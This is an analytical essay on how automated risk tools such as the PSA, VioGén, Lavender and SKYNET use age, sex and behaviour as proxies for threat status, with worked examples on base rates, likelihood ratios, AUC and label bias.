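# Age, Sex and Behaviour as Proxies for Threat Status in Automated Risk Classification

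## Threat status, risk scores and the people they sort

Automated risk classification is the use of software to sort people by the threat they pose, or seem to pose. Judges consult it when deciding whom to release before trial, and police forces consult it when deciding whom to protect. Border agencies and armed forces also use versions of it. In each case, officials want to know a person's threat status, a fact that nobody can see directly, such as whether a man belongs to an armed group or is about to attack his former wife. Because the software cannot observe threat status, it has to use a proxy, which is a recorded feature that tends to accompany it. Age and sex can both serve as proxies.

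+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on accounts from six unnamed officers, including a senior Israeli intelligence officer whom it calls B. During the war in Gaza, he reviewed targets marked by Lavender, a program that rates residents on their likeness to known militants. B. spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation and, by his account, confirmed only that the person was a man, which he could do by listening to a voice. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice meant the program had made a mistake. B. could not tell from a man's voice alone whether the speaker was a fighter or a brother who now had the fighter's phone.

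The IDF, Israel's military, disputes this. It told the Guardian that it does not use any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, that the software is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine targets independently. *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024) summarised the investigation for Fortune and noted that the magazine could not verify the officers' accounts.

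### From past cases to a decision

Such software is much better documented in American courts. In dozens of jurisdictions, judges receive a report called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) soon after an arrest. It estimates whether the person, if released before trial, will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent crime.

The PSA's developers collected 1.5 million past cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, according to APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, a handbook from the initiative that helps courts adopt the instrument. They could use only about half, because in the rest the courts had kept the person in jail or the records were incomplete. Every usable case had a label, which recorded whether the person missed court and whether the police arrested them again. The instrument would later have to predict these outcomes for new people. The developers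 then searched the files for features, or recorded characteristics, that correlated with the label. They kept nine, including age, a pending charge and earlier convictions, and gave each a number of points.

Reviewing the research in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that most criminal-justice instruments in use are additive scales of roughly this kind. A machine-learning system can use far more features and fit their weights itself, but it goes through the same stages.

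Police in Dane County, Wisconsin, arrest Tom Weller, a fictional 20-year-old, after a fight outside a bar and charge him with a violent offence, though not one of the gravest. He has a pending shoplifting charge and no convictions. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) sets out the PSA's points and the rules the county used during a field experiment there. On the scale for new violence, a current violent offence adds 2 points, or 3 if the arrested person is 20 or younger, and a pending charge adds 1. Weller therefore scores 4, the threshold at which the PSA flags someone as an elevated risk of violence.

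His other two scores are lower than the county's cutoff of level 5. On the score for any new arrest, he gets 3 points for the open charge and 2 for being 22 or younger, which puts him at level 4 of 6. On the score for missing court, he gets 1 point, which puts him at level 2. With these levels, the county's rules would normally recommend a signature bond, which lets him go home without paying anything. But a violence flag overrides that, so the judge receives a recommendation for cash bail.

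Now suppose the fight happens a year later, when Weller is 21, and every other fact stays the same. The violent offence adds 2 points instead of 3, so the total is 3, there is no flag, and the recommendation is a signature bond. The one-year difference in age changes the recommendation, though nobody has learned anything new about what he did or what he intends.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold a normative matter, because a lower threshold flags more harmless people and a higher one misses more dangerous people. According to *Forks Over Knives* (2020), an analysis of criminal-justice risk tools, agencies often adjust the predictions afterwards until the scores are distributed roughly as they expected. In the Israeli case, Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) cites reports that officers set the score above which a person could become a target.

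The last stage is the human reviewer. Weller's judge is free to ignore the PSA, so the PSA is a decision-support system, in which software scores or recommends and a person formally decides. How much the person adds varies widely. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations in a randomised trial in four Utah counties. In 46.1 per cent of cases where the judge saw the report, the judge demanded cash bail although the PSA had recommended release without it. In another 5.6 per cent of these cases, the judge was more lenient than the PSA's recommendation.

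Spanish police defer far more to their risk tool, VioGén. It uses the answers to 35 questions about reported domestic abuse to place the woman at one of five levels of risk, from "negligible" to "extreme". The level determines how the police respond. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes round-the-clock protection at the top level, a follow-up within a week for "high" and one within 30 days for "medium". It also cites a 2014 study in which officers accepted VioGén's rating 95 per cent of the time.

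Reviewers who often disagree with a score are not necessarily reviewing it well. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which seeing the PSA's recommendations did not make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. It also found that letting the algorithm decide would have made them worse. A reviewer can improve on a score by knowing something relevant that it leaves out. Judges sometimes do, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give expressions of remorse and gang tattoos as examples, but they warn that judges also react to irrelevant things such as demeanour. B. said that he checked only the person's sex and that he had "zero added value as a human".

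### Status, guilt and dangerousness

Officials use these systems to establish three different things: a legal status, a past act or a future act. A score of 80 out of 100 looks the same in each case, and engineers call all three results predictions.

In war, a person's legal status matters because international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians. According to its statement, the IDF treats members of organised armed groups, and anyone taking a direct part in hostilities, as lawful targets. A uniform, a membership roll or the sight of someone firing a weapon would largely settle a person's status, but with irregular forces, an analyst at a distance seldom has any of these. Bruun and Bo, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), point out that without uniforms, militaries must build target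 profiles from assumptions about behaviour, functions and characteristics. One of their examples is a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy in a place where migrant workers use them heavily. Even full information might leave a person's status unclear, since people disagree about whether an unpaid helper or a former member belongs to the group. Human Rights Watch stresses that in cases of doubt, the law treats the person as a civilian.

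Guilt concerns something that has already happened, so evidence of it usually exists, in witnesses' memories or on camera. But the judge decides on jail long before a trial tests that evidence. Imai and colleagues describe a Utah judge making this decision with only the charges, whatever criminal record the judge looks up, a paragraph or two sworn by the arresting officer, and sometimes the PSA. There is no hearing, and neither the defendant nor a lawyer speaks. The PSA score is calculated from the charge without assessing whether it is true, so 3 of Weller's 4 points come from an unproven offence of which the law presumes him innocent.

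Dangerousness differs from membership and guilt because it concerns a future act. More investigation might establish membership or guilt, but it can only improve a guess about what someone will do. Maria del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga, told the BBC that to grant a restraining order she needs evidence of a crime and also a threat of serious danger to the woman. VioGén bears only on the danger.

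Waiting to see what happens does not fully settle the question either. A court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. This is one reason the PSA's developers dropped so many cases from their data. Intervention also makes a risk score harder to check because, as Imai and colleagues explain, the score estimates what will happen if nobody steps in. If the police guard a woman day and night and no attack comes, the rating of "extreme" may have been wrong or the guard may have worked.

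The label a model is trained to predict is also a proxy. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) points out that courts deciding on pretrial release care about criminal activity, but nobody can observe all of it, so developers train the model on a recorded outcome instead, which for the PSA is arrest. Many crimes are never recorded, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the gap between actual and recorded crime varies with the resources police have in a given place and year. They put more trust in studies of missed court dates, which courts can record themselves.

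### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is a person wrongly flagged as a threat, and a false negative is a real threat the system misses. The base rate is the share of the whole population that has the threat status, and the positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have it.

Base rates for violence are usually low. In the Dane County experiment, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted 109 cases with a new violent offence out of 1,891, or 5.8 per cent. The table below applies a rounded rate of 6 per cent to 1,000 arrested people. The flag's performance figures are invented for illustration. It catches 60 per cent of those who go on to commit violence and wrongly selects 20 per cent of the others.

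| | New violent offence | No new violent offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36 | 188 (false positives) | 224 |
| Not flagged | 24 (false negatives) | 752 | 776 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is 36 out of 224, or 16 per cent. Five in six of the flagged people would have harmed nobody, although the flag is plainly better than chance. Accuracy, the proportion of correct answers, is 79 per cent, but it is close to useless here because a system that flagged no one would score 94 per cent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the same warning about rare outcomes. The table also includes what jailed people would have done if released, which no real court can know.

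False positives harm the person being classified, while false negatives harm third parties. For Weller, a false positive means finding money or staying in jail. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) defines a false positive in targeting as a non-threat misidentified as a threat, and there the mistake can mean death. Among false negatives, VioGén rated a woman named Lina at "medium" risk in January 2025. Three weeks later, before the 30-day follow-up was due, she died in a fire at her home, and the police arrested her former partner. About 8 per cent of the women whom VioGén rated at "negligible" risk and 14 per cent of those at "low" risk have reported further harm, according to Spanish interior ministry figures in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). A judicial review of 98 killings found that 55 of the victims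 had one of those two ratings. That proportion is not the chance that a woman with a low rating will be killed, because killings are a tiny fraction of all cases. Lowering the thresholds would protect some of these women, but it would also spread the same officers over many more who are in no danger.

### Why age and sex are tempting inputs

Someone designing a classifier under these conditions wants features that are available for everybody, and age and sex nearly are. Arrest forms include a date of birth. An observer can often guess a stranger's sex and rough age from across a street or from a video feed, and B. needed only a few seconds of someone's voice to do so. Membership of an armed group is far harder to observe, which partly explains the appeal of the "military-age male", a loose category of men and older boys whom soldiers presume able to fight. Blanchard and Bruun single out age,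 gender and race as troublesome proxies for combatant status.

Both features also correlate with violence in most recorded data. The PSA's developers kept age among their nine best predictors but left sex out, so a woman with Weller's record would get Weller's score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research in which tools that treat women like men overestimate how often women reoffend. How much either feature should change anyone's opinion of a particular man depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the feature is among people who are threats than among people who are not.

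Data on violence include only the arrests that police made and the fighters whom an army identified, so they depend on where the police or army looked. Age can also act as a proxy for a characteristic that the designers deliberately left out, such as race. Black defendants in American criminal data tend to be younger than white ones, so extra points for youth will fall more often on black defendants, even if the instrument never records race.

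## When a proxy replaces the fact it stands for

In a pretrial score, age stands in for future violence, and because black defendants tend to be younger, it may also stand in for race. People call age a "proxy" in both cases, though the two raise different problems. The word also covers features linked to a status in very different ways. A man's sex and the orders he is carrying might each raise the odds that he is a fighter, but most people would want to treat them differently, for reasons that take some care to explain.

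### Four kinds of link

Some features are part of what the status means rather than proxies for it. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* explains that in wars against armed groups, civilians become lawful targets if they take a direct part in hostilities or perform functions that indicate membership. Anyone who sees a man shooting at soldiers has therefore seen the fact that makes him a lawful target. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, makes the same distinction for discrimination: a person who acts on something that constitutes a trait is acting on the trait itself, not on a proxy. In a war between states, an enemy uniform comes close to being part of the definition, but a soldier who has surrendered may still be wearing one, and the law forbids attacking him.

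Other features are evidence because they result from the status. For example, a man carries an armed group's written orders because he belongs to it. Such evidence can mislead, since he may only be delivering an envelope for a neighbour, but people outside the group would not normally have its orders.

A feature can also correlate with the status because both have a common cause. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of an employer who tries to avoid workers with high medical costs by looking for people willing to gather shopping carts. Good health makes people both more willing to do that work and less likely to have high medical costs. In a war, living in a village that an armed group controls might make a man more likely to join the group, and it would also put the group's members among his phone contacts whether he joined or not.

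Finally, some proxies are traits of whole groups, most of whose members do not have the status. Joining a militia does not determine a person's sex or age, and in almost any population most young men do not belong to one. Being male may still be some evidence of membership if the militia recruits only men.

One way to tell a proxy from evidence of status is to ask whether it would change if the person's status changed. A man who quits the group stops receiving orders, but he is still a man living in the village. If the score depends on his sex and where he lives, quitting cannot clear him.

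The same feature often belongs in different categories in different settings. SIPRI's researchers describe a system trained on data in which enemy behaviour includes groups of young men carrying weapons. Such a system could identify hunters, or men firing into the air at a celebration, as targets. A rifle is decent evidence that a man is a fighter where only fighters own rifles, but where most households hunt, he would own one whether or not he had joined an armed group, so it mainly shows that he is from that region. Pointing it at a patrol is evidence of a quite different quality. A classifier trained where only fighters own rifles will still treat a rifle as a sign of a fighter when it is used where most households hunt.

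Prepaid phones are a similar proxy. If a group tells its members to use them, using one is evidence of membership. But the migrant workers Bruun and Bo describe also use them, for reasons unrelated to the war. SIPRI notes that a military might combine the phone with other signs, but this helps only if those signs don't apply to the same workers. Frequent calls abroad, shared lodgings and changes of address probably would apply to them.

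A man who attends a fighter's funeral may have served with the dead man, in which case his presence is evidence of his own involvement. He may instead be a cousin, and kinship might explain both why he came and why some of his relatives joined the armed group. If custom leaves burials to men, his presence also reflects his sex. A drone's camera records the same figure at the graveside in all these cases. An analyst would have to find out his relationship to the dead man, and watching more mourners would not reveal it.

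### A test for substitution

Let S be the score, D a demographic trait such as sex, and E the individual evidence, meaning everything known about the person that either forms part of the status or results from it. The trait has no effect of its own on the score if

P(S | D, E) = P(S | E)

Statisticians say that S is conditionally independent of D given E. This means that among people with the same individual evidence against them, knowing a person's sex does not help predict their score. When the equation fails, a man and a woman with identical evidence can expect different scores, and sex has replaced at least part of the fact that the system is supposed to establish.

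A proxy has also replaced threat status if the trait alone is enough for the adverse decision. This second condition is needed for decisions made without a score or where a person overrides the score.

The PSA meets the first condition, because the violence score of Weller, the fictional defendant, drops by a point between the ages of 20 and 21 while all the evidence stays the same. It does not meet the second, because youth adds that point only when the current charge is violent, so being 20 is not enough to produce a violence flag. The officer B. described something closer to the second condition, saying that once Lavender had marked a person, a man's voice was enough for approval. The IDF replies that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

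The test depends heavily on what goes into E. If an engineer counts the prepaid phone as individual evidence, a score driven by phones will pass, even if the phone mostly identifies migrant workers. Somebody therefore has to sort the features before running the test, which takes local knowledge. Tschantz illustrates how much the choice matters with the language a family speaks at home, which becomes a much better sign that they are immigrants once you know which country they live in. Sharma (2026), an employee of the lender Upstart, calls the practical use of such independence tests "nuanced and underexplored" in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*.

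A score can fail the test and still be accurate. If men are fighters more often than women with the same evidence, an accurate score will differ between the two groups.

### Two directions

Sex can be used as a proxy for threat. *Two Types of Discrimination* (Hellman, 1998) applies the term "proxy discrimination" to laws that use one classification to reach people with a different, correlated trait.

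Much of the writing on algorithms is about the reverse case, in which a neutral-looking feature stands in for sex, ethnicity or religion. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that promotes genetic testing for cancer risk among African Americans. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry genes that raise cancer risk. If the model included those genes, membership would probably stop predicting claims, which makes it a proxy for genetic risk. It would probably not be a proxy for race, even though most of the customers charged more are black, because adding race to the model would leave membership just as predictive.

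Tschantz observes that the mathematics is the same whether a trait stands in for threat or something else stands in for the trait, but people's intuitions about the two cases are often reversed. If a system uses sex as a proxy for threat, anyone can see that it uses the trait, and people argue about whether sex should count. The designers of a system that uses a phone as a proxy for nationality may sincerely believe that nationality plays no part.

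One proxy can easily stand in for another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army bars its software from using nationality. The area has 1,000 migrant workers, of whom 800 use prepaid phones, and 1,000 locals, of whom 200 do. The army's files list 8 per cent of the migrants and 2 per cent of the locals as fighters, and within each group the kind of phone makes no difference. The 1,000 prepaid users then include 68 listed fighters, 64 of them migrants and 4 of them locals, while the other 1,000 people include 32. A model that uses only phone type will rate prepaid users as more than twice as likely as the others to be fighters. The phone is standing in for nationality, and nationality for membership of an armed group. Locals who own prepaid phones also get the higher rating.

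Deleting the phone from the data might not help for long. Prince and Schwarcz argue that an algorithm without access to the obvious proxies will find less intuitive ones, which here could include money transfers abroad. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) argues more generally that if the outcome a model predicts is associated with the protected trait, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce that association.

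Scholars disagree about which neutral features count as proxies. Hellman argues that Prince and Schwarcz's test misses unintentional redlining, in which a bank's algorithm uses postcodes without any information about race. Postcodes predict loan repayment partly through income, so they would keep some predictive power after the bank controlled for race. A historical account would cover this case, because past injustice explains why postcode and race are correlated. Under American constitutional law, the test is intention. In a 1979 case about a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, when 97.7 per cent of veterans were men, the Supreme Court held that the preference was sex discrimination only if legislators had adopted it "because of" its effect on women. Hellman points out that machine learning would contain almost no proxies by that standard, since nobody tells the model to pick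 them.

For threat scores, the statistical account seems the most useful starting point, because the question is what affects the score, regardless of anyone's intent. But it needs to allow for partial proxies, such as an address, which might reflect both a person's ethnicity and how near they live to the fighting.

### Labels made by the proxy

The 8 per cent in the phone example came from the army's own files. If analysts were quicker to list migrants as fighters, the model would have learned that habit, and its output would have looked like a fact about migrants. Barocas's 2022 lecture *What Is a Proxy and Why Is It a Problem?* separates proxies among a model's inputs from proxies in the thing it predicts. The second kind is harder to catch, because every measurement of accuracy uses the label as the right answer.

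In the extreme case, the proxy creates the label. Suppose an army records every man it kills as a combatant, and its strikes kill 100 men. (Press reports attributed a rule like this to the American drone programme, and the US government denied it.) The table shows three hypothetical cases of who those men actually were.

| Fighters among the 100 men | Civilians among the 100 men | Civilians in the army's records | True error | Recorded error |
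|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 0 | 5% | 0% |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| 5 | 95 | 0 | 95% | 0% |

The recording rule makes the recorded error among men zero in every row. The recorded error would be zero even if the army had chosen its targets by lottery, so it contains no information about the strikes.

Suppose engineers train a model on records that label every dead man a combatant. The model learns to do the same. When they test it on cases they had set aside, which is normally good practice, its answer matches the label for every man, because the same rule produced the test labels. Ten times as much data labelled this way would give the same result. To find the real error, someone would need information from outside the system, such as names or an investigation on the ground.

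Arrest records measure crime less badly. An officer usually has to see or hear of something before making an arrest, so the records contain some information about conduct, but they also reflect where the police were. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that when a model is trained on such a label, giving it more information can make its predictions of crime worse. Suppose, again with invented rates, that two men have four past arrests each, and that the police make an arrest for one offence in five in the first man's neighbourhood and one in twenty in the second's. Four arrests then suggest about 20 offences by the first man and about 80 by the second. If neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime, the second man is more likely to offend in future. But a model trained to predict arrests and given each man's neighbourhood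 will score the first man higher, because he is more likely to be arrested.

The paper derives the rule that developers should leave out a feature if, with the other features held fixed, it correlates with arrest in one direction and with crime in the other. Developers can calculate the first correlation, but the second depends on offences that nobody recorded. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues analysed 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large American county, they had to simulate later offending under a range of assumptions about how much neighbourhood matters. The rule is sound, but applying it requires a guess about unrecorded offences.

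Surveys can reduce the guesswork in inferring crime from arrests. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) uses two national surveys to estimate how often each kind of offence leads to arrest in each part of the population, then divides recorded arrests by that rate to estimate actual crime. This method works for groups but not for individuals. An army fighting an irregular enemy will seldom have comparable survey data.

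*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) warns that errors in arrest labels can also compound. If the police use software that misjudges who is likely to commit violent crime, the resulting arrests may later raise the risk scores that a judge sees for the same people.

### Four points of entry

A proxy can enter through the label, the features, the threshold or the human check. Most attention goes to the features, where an engineer can delete a column marked "sex", but this doesn't change a label that already depends on sex.

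The threshold is easy to overlook because changing it doesn't change the model. For example, a score could give 30 points to any man aged 16 to 45 and up to 70 more for individual evidence. With a cutoff of 50, a man in that age range needs at least 20 points of evidence to become a target. If a commander runs short of targets and lowers the cutoff to 30, every man in that age range qualifies without any evidence. The score already met the first condition for substitution, and with the lower cutoff it also meets the second. An audit of the features would not detect this change because the features are the same.

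Human review can introduce a proxy that the software never used. If a program ranks people only by their communications, a reviewer who confirms only that the voice is male still adds sex to the decision. SIPRI warns that the speed and volume of recommendations can reduce review to "rubber stamping". It reads the law as meaning that users breach the duty to take precautions in attack if they act on a flawed recommendation without considering possible bias and verifying further. It also notes that some systems adapt to their users' preferences. Such a system could start using a reviewer's shortcut in its own classifications.

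### What the definition permits

One objection is that all classification generalises. Even the orders in a man's pocket count against him only because people who carry such orders usually belong to the group. Tschantz considers this objection and concludes that any attempt to define and eliminate proxy discrimination as such must either adopt an artificially narrow definition or "disallow almost all classification".

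The test above does not count evidence as a proxy merely because it is more common in one group. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for sickle cell anaemia. The gene is associated with race, but it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race when it bears so directly on the disease. Similarly, if an armed group recruits only men, a system that looks for people carrying the group's orders will flag mostly men. A woman carrying the same orders would get the same score, so the system is not using sex in place of that evidence. There is also no problem if the police look for a woman in her fifties because a witness described the attacker that way. Sex and age matter in that case because they match a description of one particular person.

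Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) also raise the problem of harmless associations in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*. In one example, a bank's choice of postcodes is unrelated to race, although the bank could have worked out race from the same data. They look for a step inside the program that both tracks the protected trait closely and changes the output. Even when they find one, they leave it to human judgement whether its use is acceptable.

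So the extra point for being 20 counts as substitution, but that alone doesn't make it wrong. For Hellman, calling a feature a proxy for a protected trait means holding it to the standard that would apply to the trait itself. That standard is demanding, but some uses will meet it. She notes that a minimum driving age of sixteen is clearly permissible even though it treats people differently by age. The definition doesn't settle whether generalising about people is morally justified, which needs a separate argument.

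The law of war does not settle when a proxy may stand in for threat status. Some experts SIPRI consulted think very general target profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each person individually, while others stress that the law gives armed forces broad discretion over their profiles. The rule against adverse distinction prohibits unfavourable treatment based on characteristics such as sex or religion without an objective and reasonable justification. It plainly protects prisoners, but states have not agreed on whether it covers the choice of targets. According to SIPRI, lawful discretion does not extend to an unreasonable criterion that causes foreseeable and systematic errors. A profile that treated every man with a rifle as a fighter in a region where most households hunt would probably rely on such a criterion.

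## What a demographic correlation shows about one person

Arithmetic can make a profile's errors foreseeable. For a rule as simple as "treat every adult man as a fighter", anyone can work out the errors in advance from the base rate of fighters and the likelihood ratio of being an adult man.

In a hypothetical territory of one million people, 250,000 are adult men. An armed group there has 30,000 fighters, all adult men, and everyone else is a civilian. The assumption that all fighters are adult men favours the use of age and sex as proxies, because real armed groups often include some women and boys.

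### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the number of people who have the threat status with the number who do not. The odds that a random resident is a fighter are 30,000 to 970,000, or about 1 to 32. Bayes' rule gives the odds after someone learns that the resident has a particular feature:

odds after = odds before × P(feature | fighter) / P(feature | civilian)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, learning about the feature should change nobody's mind.

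Every fighter is an adult man, so the top of the fraction is 1. Of the 970,000 civilians, 220,000 are adult men, so the bottom is 0.227 and the ratio is about 4.4. Multiplying the starting odds by 4.4 gives 3 to 22, a probability of 12 per cent.

The correlation is real, and an adult man is four times as likely to be a fighter as a person picked at random from the population. The rule "adult man" flags every fighter, but 220,000 of the 250,000 people it flags, or 88 per cent, are not fighters.

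The rule fails even though the correlation behind it is already as strong as it can be. The top of the fraction, the share of fighters who have the feature, cannot exceed 1, so a feature that 22.7 per cent of civilians share can never have a ratio above 4.4. Age and sex are nearly always common features, which limits what they can show about one person. A narrower age band helps a little but misses more fighters. If 80,000 of the men were in their twenties and 20,000 of those were fighters, a rule that flagged only men in their twenties would still be wrong about three in four of them, and it would miss a third of the fighters.

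### Accuracy borrowed from demography

Engineers often summarise a score's performance with the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that a randomly chosen fighter has a higher score than a randomly chosen civilian, with a tie counting as half. Random scores get 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

Suppose a program gives every adult man a score of 1 and everyone else 0. A random fighter scores higher than the 77.3 per cent of civilians who are women or children, and ties with the 22.7 per cent who are adult men. The AUC is therefore 0.773 plus half of 0.227, or about 0.89, which many developers would consider good. But all adult men have the same score, so among them the AUC is 0.5, and the program is no better than chance at telling fighters from civilians.

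More generally, if a program ranks every man above every woman and child, then

AUC overall = 0.773 + 0.227 × AUC among men

A program with an AUC of 0.7 among men would score 0.93 overall, which looks like a small improvement on 0.89. A program that ranked men in exactly the wrong order, with every civilian above every fighter, would still score 0.77. Accuracy over a whole population can therefore come almost entirely from separating men from women and children, which a reviewer could do without software.

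Testers should therefore measure accuracy among the people whom the system might realistically flag. Similarly, according to *A Nonparametric Bayesian Approach to the Rare Type Match Problem*, the weight of a DNA match should depend on how common the profile is among potential perpetrators. By B.'s account, Lavender's reviewers confirmed only that the target was male, so the relevant figure would be Lavender's accuracy among men.

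### What individual evidence has to add

For an adult man in the territory, the odds start at 3 to 22. The table shows how large the likelihood ratio of the remaining evidence about him must be to reach various levels of confidence.

| Probability that he is a fighter | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7.3 |
| 75% | 22 |
| 90% | 66 |
| 95% | 139 |
| 99% | 726 |

A ratio of 66 is hard to reach. If 60 per cent of fighters show some sign, no more than about 0.9 per cent of civilian men can show it too. The sign would then pick out 18,000 fighters and 2,000 civilians. An army that attacked everyone with the sign would attack all of those civilians, despite being 90 per cent confident that each target was a fighter.

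Arithmetic cannot determine which row of the table to require. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, a paper on forensic evidence, explains that the threshold with the best overall consequences depends on how many guilty and innocent people are being assessed. It also cites the legal scholar E. K. Cheng, who thinks courts have a separate duty to keep the risk of convicting an innocent person low.

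Analysts seldom have one sign with a likelihood ratio of 66, so they combine weaker ones. Multiplying the ratios together works only if the signs are independent among fighters and also among civilians. Suppose half of all adult men in the territory drive at night, fighters and civilians alike, and no women or children do. Measured over the whole population, night driving has a likelihood ratio of 4.4, the same as being an adult man. An analyst who multiplied the two would count a male night driver's age and sex twice, and put the probability that he is a fighter at 38 per cent. The correct figure is still 12 per cent, because fighters and civilian men are equally likely to drive at night.

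The same mistake can happen with signs that have nothing to do with sex. Suppose 40 per cent of fighters and 10 per cent of civilian men own a prepaid phone, and the same percentages call numbers in a certain valley and visit its market. Each sign has a ratio of 4. Multiplying the three ratios gives 64, which would make the probability that a man with all three signs is a fighter almost 90 per cent. But if all three signs come from living in the valley, and the same men show all three, then together they provide no more evidence than one. They pick out 12,000 fighters and 22,000 civilians, so the probability is 35 per cent.

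The correct method is to compare how common the second sign is among fighters and civilians who already show the first, then do the same for each further sign among people who show all the earlier ones. This requires data on combinations of signs, which quickly become scarce when an army has identified few fighters.

### SKYNET

The best-documented military example involves very few identified cases. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces slides from June 2012 in which staff of the US National Security Agency (NSA) described a search for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. They had records from about 55 million phones and calculated 80 features for each, describing its owner's travel and calls. The Intercept also published a second NSA presentation, which lists swapping SIM cards and frequently switching a phone off among the behaviours of interest. The same arithmetic applies to these behavioural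 proxies as to age and sex.

The analysts had phone identifiers for seven known couriers. For each courier in turn, they trained a model on the other six and on ordinary phones, then checked whether it could identify the one left out. For comparison, they used 100,000 random phones, whose owners they assumed were not couriers. Their best initial model was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. With the threshold set so that it missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the random phones. After the analysts added more training examples, the rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

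Applied to 55 million phones, a false positive rate of 0.18% gives 99,000 false positives, and a rate of 0.008% gives 4,400. Grothoff and Porup (2016), in *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, gave 15,000 for the lower rate because they applied it to Pakistan's whole population, including people whose phones the NSA had not analysed.

The model finds half the couriers and flags 0.18 per cent of other phones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 278. In the invented territory, evidence that strong would raise the probability for an adult man from 12 to 97 per cent. In Pakistan the resulting probability is far lower because couriers are so rare. The slides don't include an estimate of their number, but if there were 1,000, the model would flag 500 of them along with 99,000 other people, so about one flagged phone in 200 would belong to a courier. At the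 lower error rate, it would be about one in ten.

Those figures also depend on the NSA's error rates being correct. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Grothoff and Porup that if the agency had tested the model on its training records, its assessment was "completely bullshit". According to the slides, the analysts used a better procedure, holding out each courier in turn. Ball also complained that there were too few couriers, which is harder to answer. A model that finds three or four out of seven could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 10 to 90 per cent. Grothoff and Porup add that the seven came from a known cluster, so the held-out courier may have resembled the other six more than an unknown courier would. Ball expected the model to miss terrorists who behaved differently from the ones it had trained on.

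The random phones pose the same problem as the women and children in the territory. By the NSA's count, couriers travelled more than typical phone owners in Pakistan, so a model could do well on this test largely by picking out people who travel. Telling a courier from a lorry driver or a trader would be much harder, and the published results do not show how well the model did that. One hint is that the analysts noted an earlier, simpler detector performed "much worse" against phones that had been in Pakistan, had never left the region and did not belong to the United States or its intelligence partners.

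To find additional training examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept phones with "interesting" travel patterns. Travel patterns therefore helped determine the label, so the model would learn to use them whether or not they distinguished couriers from other people.

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan "absolutely" denied this to The Intercept, and said that his job required him to interview key people in the region. The model arguably worked as a way to find people who travel to meet militants, but it could not establish membership because its features could not distinguish a courier from a reporter.

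George Danezis, a computer scientist at University College London, told Grothoff and Porup that there would be fewer false positives if the agency applied the model only to people close to known suspects, because the base rate would be higher. Suppose analysts first narrowed the search to 10,000 contacts, 100 of them couriers. With the 0.18 per cent error rate, the model would flag 50 couriers and about 18 other people. That is a large improvement, but it assumes that the error rate is the same for suspects' contacts as for random strangers. If the contacts travelled and used their phones more like couriers, and the error rate among them was 5 per cent, the model would flag 495 innocent people along with the 50 couriers.

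Grothoff and Porup suggested that thousands of innocent people might have died because of the programme. They quoted a former head of both the NSA and the CIA as saying "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations. The NSA did not answer their repeated requests for comment. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) called the programme's purpose unclear and noted that it might have been used only for surveillance.

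SKYNET's role in any strike is not established, and there is a good case for the more modest reading. The analysts called their results "preliminary", and the second presentation lists the courier models as one tool among many, with analysts sorting through the output. Couriers are also more useful to an intelligence agency alive, since they may lead it to the people whose messages they carry. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it much more likely that such programmes informed human decisions alongside other intelligence than that they chose targets alone. Zaidan later sued the US government, arguing that his appearance in the slides made it plausible that he was on its kill list. Midpage's case summary, *Zaidan v. Trump*, reports that the court dismissed his claim for lack of standing.

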